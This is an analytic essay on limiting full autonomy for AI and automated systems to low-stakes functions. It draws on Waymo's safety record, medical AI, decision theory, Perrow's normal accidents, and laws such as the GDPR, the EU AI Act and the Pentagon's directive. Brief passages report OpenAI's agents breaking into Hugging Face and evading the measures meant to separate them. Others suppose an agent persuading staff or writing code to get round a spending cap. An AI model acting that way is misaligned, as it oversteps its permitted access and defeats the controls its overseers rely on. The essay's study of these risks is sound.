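Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, as one would expect when they all run the same software. Suppose road crews introduce a confusing new sign, and each of 1,000 human drivers has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. About 10 will misread it, and almost certainly no more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 cars use the same program, which has a 1% chance of misreading the sign. The average is still 10 errors, but there is a 99% chance that none of the cars makes the mistake and a 1% chance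 that all 1,000 do.

Waymo's first recall covered 444 vehicles and followed two minor collisions, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. By Waymo's account, a truck was towing a pickup backwards and at an odd angle through Phoenix when one of the company's cars misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

Waymo's trouble with school buses lasted longer. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off. The Austin school district listed 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed one, according to The Robot Report. Northeastern University's *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025. But on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a bus in Austin whose stop arms were still out, and the NTSB mentions a further report from two days later.

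Human errors are not entirely independent either. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, including an ordinary car that was following the Waymo. Fog and public holidays also cause many people to crash at the same time. But a software update can introduce the same fault into thousands of autonomous vehicles overnight, which has no equivalent among human drivers.

A shared program also has an advantage, because a successful repair reaches every car, while each new generation of teenagers has to learn separately not to text while driving. Frequent faults would also show up quickly. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week and normally has about three injury crashes in that time. If an update made the cars only as good as average human drivers, there would be about 15 a week, and Waymo would probably notice within days.

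A fault that needs an unusual trigger could stay hidden for years and then affect many cars at once. A small remote staff is enough only if the cars need help at different times. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some first requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo later explained that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were slow, and cars stood still in the road.

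Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software keeps changing, so the cars on the road today may not run the same software that produced the safety record. The 271 million miles show that Waymo has been good at releasing safe software. This is reassuring about the next version, but none of those miles were driven with it.

### Operating limits and remote help

Waymo earned its safety record under restrictions. Its cars have driven only on urban roads it had already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). California approved its passenger service in four steps between July 2019 and August 2023, according to a Waymo filing, and the company began with human drivers on board. When a car cannot continue, it is supposed to stop somewhere safe or ask for help.

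These measures work best at low speed. A car at 65 miles per hour carries almost seven times as much energy as the same car at 25, and stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash. Moving onto freeways therefore made any crash likely to be more severe and made stopping, one of the main safeguards, less effective.

Reimer thinks that because the system uses remote staff, "It is not autonomous driving." Waymo replies that an independent audit found its remote assistance consistent with good industry practice, and that its cars are autonomous by the industry's standards. They disagree about which function determines whether a car is autonomous.

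In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road in Santa Monica. The car slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the collision, and the child had minor injuries, according to the company's account in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The braking removed nearly nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. No remote worker could have seen the camera feed and braked in time, so the car was fully autonomous for that function.

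The school bus incident on 12 January was different because a human took part in the decision. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No", and it then drove past the bus.

Waymo's success depends on limits that people chose and regulators enforced, as critics of full autonomy can fairly point out. But driving within those limits is still a high-stakes function, since a car can kill a pedestrian at 25 miles per hour. If cities had allowed full autonomy only where the worst credible error was small, they would have kept these cars off the road, and average human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 841 more injury crashes than Waymo's did. The real number might be lower, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, but a rule meant to protect people would still have led to many more injuries.

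### Retinal scans and repeat prescriptions

In medicine, harm from an autonomous system can develop slowly. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes. The program detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

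A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist unnecessarily. A missed case can end in blindness, but the disease usually takes years to get that far, and the patient is due for another screening in twelve months. If each year's result were independent, the program would miss the same patient twice less than 2% of the time. The results are probably not independent, because the software may miss the same unusual pattern every year. An occasional examination by a person would help, even if that person were less accurate on average, because they would tend to make different mistakes from the software.

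Utah began a trial in January 2026 in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Politico reported at the launch that the trial covered about 190 common drugs that patients were already taking and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system worked alone.

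The exclusions remove many of the worst outcomes, such as supplying an addict. The review provides only limited reassurance, because by the 3/*p* rule, 250 renewals without a mistake show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%, which would still allow 12,000 mistakes in a million renewals. Mistakes may also be hard to spot. A taxi hitting a pole is obvious, but if the program renews a drug for someone whose kidneys have started to fail, the patient may only feel tired for a few months. A trial like this needs somebody to keep checking a sample of patients after the first 250.

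### How long software agents work alone

Far more autonomous systems now run on computers than on roads, and much less is known about their safety. Anthropic's study of its agents' autonomy found that its programming agent typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures are old for this field and predate the company's decision to make automated checks the default. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept going for days.

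People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users let the programming agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is reasonable for code they can restore from a backup.

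The study estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's public interface. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,200 actions an hour would take about 10 irreversible ones an hour, or roughly 230 in a day of running unattended.

No AI company appears to publish a comparison like Waymo's, showing its agents' harmful actions per million alongside the rate for people doing the same work. This would be harder to produce because an agent's actions vary more in their consequences than miles driven do. An agent might read a file, or it might delete a hospital's records. Until someone attempts such a comparison, outsiders cannot check a company's claim that its agents are safer than human staff.

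## From possible catastrophe to a limit on full autonomy

Critics finally conclude that because some functions could end in catastrophe, people should keep full autonomy out of them. This conclusion needs another premise, because people often accept small risks of catastrophe, for example when they build a dam above a city. Critics can supply this premise by calculating an expected loss, by arguing for precaution when nobody knows the probabilities, or by adopting the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that some systems will have accidents whatever their designers do.

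### Expected loss

The expected loss from a failure is the harm it would cause multiplied by its probability. On this approach, full autonomy is acceptable if people gain more from it than they should expect to lose.

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent decide refund requests without human approval. The agent saves the shop $1 per request, but once in 1,000 requests it makes a mistake that costs $50. The expected loss from mistakes is 5 cents per request, which leaves an expected net gain of 95 cents. Over 10,000 requests, the shop should expect about ten mistakes and a net gain of $9,500.

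This calculation assumes that mistakes are scattered. But an update might make the agent misread the returns policy and pay out wrongly on 10,000 requests in a row before anyone notices. That would cost $500,000, the net gain from about 526,000 ordinary requests. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, the shop loses money overall if this happens more than about once in 53 days. By the 3/*p* rule, the shop would need about 160 days without such a fault to be 95% confident that it is rarer than that, which is a long trial for a shop but a feasible one.

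Now suppose a water authority lets software control the flood gates above a city. The authority gains $1,000 each time the software moves a gate without waiting for an operator, but a wrong movement during a storm could cause $10 billion of damage. The authority breaks even when

*p* × $10,000,000,000 = $1,000,

which makes *p* one in 10 million. Showing that the software fails less often than this would take about 30 million movements without a failure. At ten movements a day, that is about 8,200 years, and most of the movements would happen in fine weather, when they reveal little about storms. The software may well be reliable enough, but the authority cannot find out by trying it.

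Comparing options by expected loss also means counting only the average result. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues instead that reasonable people can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. For example, reasonable people may differ on whether to take $4 for certain or a single coin flip that pays $10 or nothing. If the same choice is repeated many times, almost everyone should choose the flips, because their payouts will average very close to $5.

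The refund agent's scattered mistakes are like the long series, while the flood gates are more like a single flip. At the break-even failure rate, 30 years of automatic control would bring in about $110 million and carry a 1.1% chance of flooding the city. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person weights the better outcomes by the square of their probability. The chance of no failure, 1 − *p*, then counts as (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, or roughly 1 − 2*p*, so the flood has twice its usual weight. This person would accept only one failure in 20 million movements, and it would take about 60 million trials to show that the failure rate is that low.

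Buchak adds that when a decision affects other people and we do not know how they feel about risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this principle to future generations, but it also suits people who live below a dam and never agreed to let software control it.

### Comparing the machine with a person

Human operators can also open the wrong gate. If they cause a disaster once in a million movements, the authority should prefer the software at any disaster rate below 1.1 in a million, rather than only below one in 10 million, because its $1,000 advantage offsets the expected cost of one extra disaster per 10 million movements. Demonstrating that the software meets this threshold would still take about 2.7 million movements, or 750 years.

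The authority does not know its operators' failure rate either. A dam that has gone 30 years without a disaster has a record of about 110,000 movements, which shows only that the rate is probably below one in 36,000. But people have run dams for generations, so engineers can learn from the records of many other dams, and they know a lot about how operators fail. A new version of the software has no such record, and it may have the same fault at every dam.

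The roboticist Ronald Arkin has applied this comparison to war, arguing that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or revenge. That may be true, but it is a claim about what engineers could achieve. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) criticise a similar case by Riesen for weapons that reliably follow the laws of war, because he does not explain whose laws he means or how anyone would validate the reliability. The question about validation is the harder one. Adewumi and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper in which Arkin worried that autonomous AI was advancing faster than people could understand its implications or make adequate policies for it.

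Driverless taxis show that a machine can do better than people at a dangerous task, and that refusing autonomy would then lead to deaths or at least many injuries. A taxi company can establish this because injury crashes are frequent enough to count and each one normally hurts only a few people. A water authority can't gather equivalent evidence, because the first failure it could learn from might destroy the city. The objection that humans also make mistakes is therefore weaker where the whole loss could come at once than where failures are common and limited.

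### Precaution when nobody knows the probability

If the authority cannot estimate the failure rate at all, it cannot calculate an expected loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that in some such cases people should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his example, in which option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take B.

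As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

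- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The option they would reject has unacceptable possible outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The flood gates fit these conditions fairly well. Nobody knows how the software would behave in a storm unlike any before, and a flooded city is a realistic and unacceptable outcome. At ten movements a day, keeping operators in the loop would cost the authority $3.65 million a year, which it could treat as an insurance premium. But the case for keeping them depends on their being fast enough. If a flash flood could overwhelm the dam while they were still deciding what to do, the city might flood under either option, and maximin would give the authority no reason to prefer operators to software.

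The refund agent does not meet the third condition, since a shop can normally recover from its mistakes. Driverless taxis on city streets do not meet the first two, because Waymo has published injury rates and people care a great deal about the injuries the cars avoid. A human driver can also kill a child, so the worst outcome of a single trip is much the same with or without a driver. Maximin gives a reason to worry about a fault across a whole fleet, but not about a single taxi being driverless.

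Sunstein thinks the second condition rarely holds in real disputes about regulation. If people could remove the danger of a catastrophe for almost nothing, they would not need a principle to decide to do it. He writes that by eliminating the worst cases of AI, "we will also lose extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." He also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends all it has on preventing the first, it has nothing left for the others, or for lesser harms that are 90% likely.

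He does not reject maximin entirely. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, banning it because of the possible loss would be foolish. Strong precautions make sense when the possible loss is enormous and the gains from taking the risk are modest.

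Complete ignorance of the probabilities is also rare, in Sunstein's view, and a rough range may be enough. If engineers are confident that the gate software fails between once in 100 million and once in a billion movements, the authority can go ahead on expected-loss grounds, because every rate in that range is below break-even. If they put it between once in 100,000 and once in a million, the authority should refuse unless its operators fail about as often. If the range includes the break-even rate, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, and there is a stronger case for relying on precaution.

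Sunstein notes that the standard examples in this literature, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Critics of full autonomy should expect some of their own examples to become outdated too, so any limit should include a way to lift it. Authorities that do adopt full autonomy can preserve their ability to return to human control. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares some precautions to buying an option to prevent the harm later. The water authority could keep its manual controls and continue training operators, even if the software usually moved the gates.

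A sceptic may object that almost any act could end in catastrophe. A refused refund might make a customer miss a train, lose a job and eventually start a war, but a ban on refund agents might start a war just as easily. The usual answer is that precaution applies only to realistic possibilities. The philosopher Hopster finds that scholars agree on this despite their other disputes. To be useful, a test of realism must not exclude the moon echoes at Thule or the Cruise crash, though both would have sounded far-fetched beforehand.

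People can avoid this problem by asking whether a harm is realistic, without having to predict exactly how it would happen. Nobody had to predict that the moon would set off a missile warning system to know that the system could give a false warning, or predict a hit-and-run in the next lane to know that a moving car could crush someone. By contrast, a refund agent that can only pay small sums to a shop's customers could not realistically flood a city.

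### Accidents that nobody can design out

Perrow's argument does not require an estimate of probability. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, describes two properties that make a system prone to accidents. In a complex system, small failures can interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly because nobody can easily delay a step or substitute another. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. Systems with both properties will occasionally have accidents that no one could have foreseen. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built.

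His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which combined four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

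Perrow concluded that people should abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

However, an accident can be inevitable in the long run but very unlikely in anyone's lifetime. If the gate software fails once in 10 million movements, the authority should expect to wait about 2,700 years for the first failure. Perrow's theory is a reason not to assume the risk is zero, but critics still need to decide how much risk is too much.

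The theory also explains less of the historical record than one might expect. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. The entry also stresses that catastrophes are hard to produce. After the gas leak at Bhopal killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases with similar potential in the United States over 20 years. None became a comparable disaster, because other conditions, such as a large nearby population with no warning, were missing.

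Perrow's argument supports a limit on autonomy mainly where autonomy makes a system more complex or more tightly coupled. It is not an argument against autonomy as such, since Three Mile Island had many human operators. Removing them would have removed both the people who made the accident worse and the newcomer who understood it. The encyclopedia entry classes dams as tightly coupled but simple, because people can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. If the authority adds a learned program that coordinates 12 gates using weather forecasts and upstream readings, the dam becomes more complex and therefore much more like a nuclear plant.

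Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow too pessimistic. They think he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Backups make systems more complicated and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. But engineers can also make a system simpler or put more slack into it. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes in time.

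Dulac and colleagues also point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink a ship. This is a good answer to the claim that unforeseen cases make safety impossible. Someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable, and Dulac and colleagues regard that as partly a moral and political question that engineers cannot settle.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

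In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply similar concerns to software agents. They sort agents into five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. The last column of the table below gives a hypothetical example of each level in the shop's refund department.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control | In a refund department |
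|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The whole program | Rewords a reply to a customer |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | What happens on each path | Sorts messages into refunds and complaints |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including the inputs | Which functions the program runs | Fills in the amount on a refund form |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Checks the order, pays the refund and closes the case |
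| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | Writes a program that changes the payment system |

These levels do not measure supervision. A multi-step agent that pays refunds unsupervised is fully autonomous in the usual sense, but Mitchell and colleagues would put it one level below the top. A programming agent that writes new code but needs approval to run it has a human in the loop.

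Mitchell and colleagues assessed how the risks and benefits for 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, change as agents become more autonomous. They concluded that risks to people rise with autonomy and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

Their ratings rest on research literature, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They did not count accidents at each level, so the claim that risk rises from one level to the next is their judgment about what could go wrong. That judgment is sensible, but a reader who trusts AI companies more could rate the risks lower from the same material.

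Their argument about security is stronger because it depends on how the agents work. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches its developers did not foresee. The authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

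The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is much weaker. In Mitchell and colleagues' own analysis, agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, and programmers now routinely use agents that write and run code. The paper's table of levels would classify all such agents as fully autonomous. Elsewhere the paper reserves the term for agents that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent working in a properly sealed environment. The narrower definition makes the proposal easier to defend because it does not rule out many useful tools.

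They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good reason to keep humans in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on a refund agent, because the shop can discover the agent's mistakes the next morning.

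Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They call an AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their 12 arguments will always apply. That seems too confident, since many of the arguments concern faults in current models, such as bias and deception, and the case for limiting autonomy would change if developers could show that they had fixed these faults.

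### Limiting what a system can do

An objection to allowing full autonomy in low-stakes functions is that nobody can know an unpredictable system's mistakes will be small.

The natural reply is to limit the system's powers instead of predicting its behaviour. A designer may not know what a calculator program will do with a strange input, but can be sure it will not send an email if it has no network connection. A developer who wants to supervise an agent less can compensate by taking away some of its tools.

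Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a more detailed version of this reply. They propose that an organisation define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In their example, an agent rebooks business trips after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is no more than $200. It can put a hold on a fare, but must escalate to a person if the trip is international or the fare goes over the limit.

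An action falls inside the envelope only if the agent is sufficiently likely to have understood the task, used acceptable evidence, followed the permitted procedure and had the authority to act. The required probability rises with the severity of the action. Armesto and Kolb leave organisations to set the thresholds, but expected loss suggests one way to do it. If a correct action gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, the agent should act only when its probability *c* of being right satisfies

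*c* × *G* > (1 − *c*) × *L*, or *c* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

For a refund, with *G* at $1 and *L* at $50, the threshold is about 98%. For a flood gate, it is about 99.99999%.

This rule matches the critics' intuition well, but the paper is a conceptual framework and reports no tests of a working system. It also does not specify who estimates the probability. If the agent does, its estimate may be badly wrong in the unanticipated cases that worry the critics. An agent that has misread the returns policy may be 99.9% confident about each of its 10,000 wrong refunds. And because the rule concerns whether the organisation has authorised an action, a company with a reckless policy could enforce its envelope perfectly and still permit very dangerous actions.

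A fixed limit that does not depend on the agent's judgment is safer. Suppose the shop pays refunds from a separate account that holds $20,000, and only a person can refill it, after checking ten recent refunds. The agent cannot pay out more than $20,000 before a person checks its work, whatever goes wrong with it. Even if all 10,000 requests in a day led to a $50 refund, the person would refill the account 25 times and, at 20 seconds per refund checked, spend less than an hour and a half on the checks. If a fault made one refund in 20 wrong, a check of ten refunds would miss it about 60% of the time, but the fault would cost only about $1,000 per refill.

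The limit works only if the agent cannot get round it. If the agent can send emails, it might persuade a tired employee to refill the account without looking, and if it can write code, it might find another way into the payment system. OpenAI's agents got round the measures meant to keep them apart. A bank's refusal to make payments above the account's balance is a fairly dependable barrier because the check is simple and the agent does not run it. Limits on an agent that has open internet access and can write its own software are much harder to be sure about, since nobody can list everything it might be able to do.

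For some functions, a system can't do its job without the dangerous power, so limiting its powers would not help. In a sudden storm, the water authority's software may need to open the gates fully within minutes. Letting the software open them only a little each hour would give operators time to notice a mistake, but it could also prevent the software from responding to the storm in time. The authority therefore has to rely on the software's behaviour.

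### A test for low-stakes functions

These considerations suggest a test that people could apply before allowing a system to act without supervision:

1. List what the system could do with its access, tools and physical strength, including things nobody wants it to do.
2. Suppose that it uses these powers in the worst realistic way until somebody would notice and could stop it.
3. Suppose that every copy of the system does the same at once.
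4. Check that the resulting harm would be small, reversible and contained.
5. Check that the limits on its powers would hold even if the system itself had failed.

The second and third steps deal with the objection that many small actions add up. One wrong refund is trivial, but 10,000 could ruin a small shop. If 1,000 shops used the same agent without spending limits, the fault could cost them $500 million. Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both. They therefore require an envelope to cover whole sequences of actions, with limits on cumulative risk.

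| Function | Worst realistic result before someone can stop it | Low-stakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with no spending limit | $500,000 lost at each shop that uses it | No |
| Refund agent with a $20,000 account | $20,000 lost at each shop | Yes, for shops that can afford it |
| Delivery robot at walking pace | An elderly person trips over it and breaks a hip | Borderline |
| Driverless taxi | Deaths, perhaps in several cars with the same fault | No |
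| Flood-gate controller | A flooded city | No |

Applying the test to the delivery robot still requires judgment. The robot could break someone's hip, which is serious for that person, but so could a cyclist carrying the same groceries. A city might reasonably allow the robots on wide pavements and keep them away from a hospital entrance.

Driverless taxis clearly fail the test and yet appear to prevent many injuries, so the test works better as a default than as a strict rule. People can let a system act alone in a low-stakes function without much evidence about its behaviour, because its mistakes would do little harm. Before a system acts alone in a high-stakes function, its makers should show that it causes less harm than people do in the conditions where it will work, and that a shared fault would not cancel this advantage. Waymo has shown much of this for city streets. A water authority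 probably could not show it for a flood-gate controller, so the default limit would still apply there.

Even a default limit on full autonomy does harm if a system is safer than people, because the system would have saved people during the extra years of testing. Regulators can reduce this harm by accepting evidence in stages, but they cannot avoid it completely, because at the start nobody knows which systems are safe.

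### Rivals who do not hold back

Rivals that ignore such a limit often gain little advantage, which weakens the objection of a company or an army that accepts the limit in principle but doubts its rivals will follow it. The shop that checks its refund account spends perhaps $50 a day on the checks and keeps nearly all of its $9,500 gain, so a competitor that skips them is hardly better off. An automatic stop would not have slowed Knight Capital's normal trading, and a city gains nothing by running its dam as recklessly as a neighboring city does. Competition puts much more pressure on human approval, which takes time at every step, than on limits to a system's powers.

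War is the hardest case, because a slower defence may fail completely. An army that requires human approval for every shot at an incoming missile could lose the people it is defending. Autonomous defence and human-approved defence then both have a catastrophic worst case, so precaution alone does not favour requiring human approval.

But this argument covers only functions in which seconds matter and the enemy sets the pace. It does not justify letting a machine choose targets for a strike planned days ahead, or launch a counterattack in response to a warning that people have time to check. In those functions, either side's recklessness could start a war by mistake and endanger both, so each has some reason to accept a shared limit. Adewumi and colleagues mention that more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers have signed an open letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human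 control. Their signatures show that many experts would welcome such a limit, but an army would want to be able to verify that its enemies were keeping to it.

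## Laws and policies that tie permitted autonomy to the stakes

Existing laws usually define a class of important decisions, then require a person either to make the final decision or to supervise the machine. They rarely forbid full autonomy outright.

Suppose a government agency wants to use software to decide applications for disability benefits. Someone wrongly refused could lose their home, although an appeal might restore the money months later. The agency would have different duties under the European Union's data protection law, a Canadian government directive and the EU's AI Act.

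### Legal and similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of a program refusing an online credit application or rejecting a job applicant. Refusing a disability benefit clearly has a legal effect.

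The right has three broad exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person demand human intervention and contest the result. A parliament could therefore let the agency's program refuse claims by itself, with a human available only on appeal.

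The word "solely" also creates a possible loophole, because an agency might employ a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. European regulators' guidance requires any human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that the bureau's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though they formally decide whether to grant the loan.

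Recent changes mostly favour automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that the contract exception could apply even where a human could have made the decision. Britain, which kept the article after leaving the EU, relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Britain's general restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records in a disability claim.

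Article 22 of the GDPR measures stakes by the effect on one person. An AI agent's wrongful refusal of a $50 refund at a shop would probably fall below the threshold, even if the agent did the same to 10,000 customers.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs federal departments, comes closer to a graded limit on autonomy. It sorts systems by how severe, lasting and reversible their effects are likely to be:

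| Level | Likely effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

A program that can refuse disability benefit might well belong in Level III, in which case it could recommend a refusal but not issue one. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply.

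A department determines its system's level by answering a questionnaire. A score between 51% and 75% of the maximum means Level III. But reporting strong enough safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality, lowers the score by 15%. A system that scored 58% would then fall below 50%, into Level II, and could make decisions without a human.

Good safeguards make mistakes less likely, which is a reason to reward them with a discount. However, they do not reduce the harm to someone who wrongly loses the benefit. Critics of full autonomy measure stakes by the worst credible outcome, so they object that the discount lets a department remove the human from the decision without making that outcome any less severe.

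### Supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines high-risk systems mainly by listing uses. The list covers many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing, critical infrastructure and access to public benefits. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery, but excludes military systems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy.

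Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It would probably allow the agency's program to refuse hundreds of claims an hour while a trained official monitored a sample and could stop the program, though Article 22 might still forbid this. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though governments can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

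The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Pentagon's directive

Since 2012, US policy on autonomous weapons has rested on Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for keeping this phrase without clarifying it. A commander might exercise judgment by approving each target, or by releasing a drone over a valley for six hours and letting it select targets.

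The directive determines which weapons need extra review, and according to Lawfare it does not ban any, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt, as long as they do not select people as targets. The Pentagon therefore allows autonomy most readily where people have the least time to intervene, which is reasonable for shooting down missiles.

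An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially. This is sensible because a weapon tested in one place may fail in another. But somebody has to decide what counts as substantial, and a small amount of retraining can change a learned system's behaviour in areas its developers did not test.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

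On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Defense Secretary in a letter that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He noted that the existing procedures also ensure that weapons stay within a set area and that people can stop them. The 90 days ended in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

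### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026, the Pentagon decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions from its contract, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans.

In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and could not be trusted to exercise the judgment of trained troops. He supported partially autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defence. He therefore objected to the reliability of the systems available at the time, and better evidence could in principle remove that objection.

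The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using the models for weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. It then named the company a supply chain risk, one of the actions that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented and coercive. The June presidential memorandum went further by preventing suppliers from withdrawing a model from military use on their own initiative, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

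The Pentagon has a point about who should decide, because an elected government answers to voters for how it fights and a company does not. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit, because neither a treaty nor the Pentagon's own directive bans fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had no interest in such weapons, it would have given up little at the time by accepting a clause that excluded them, though it might have wanted to keep the option for later.

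Anthropic's restriction applies only to the company's own models, and only when no human approves the target, so it probably would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab.

### Banning weapons that nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and those that are unpredictable, and restrict all others. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) defines unpredictable weapons as those whose operator cannot predict the outcome of the use of force, because of the weapons' design or use.

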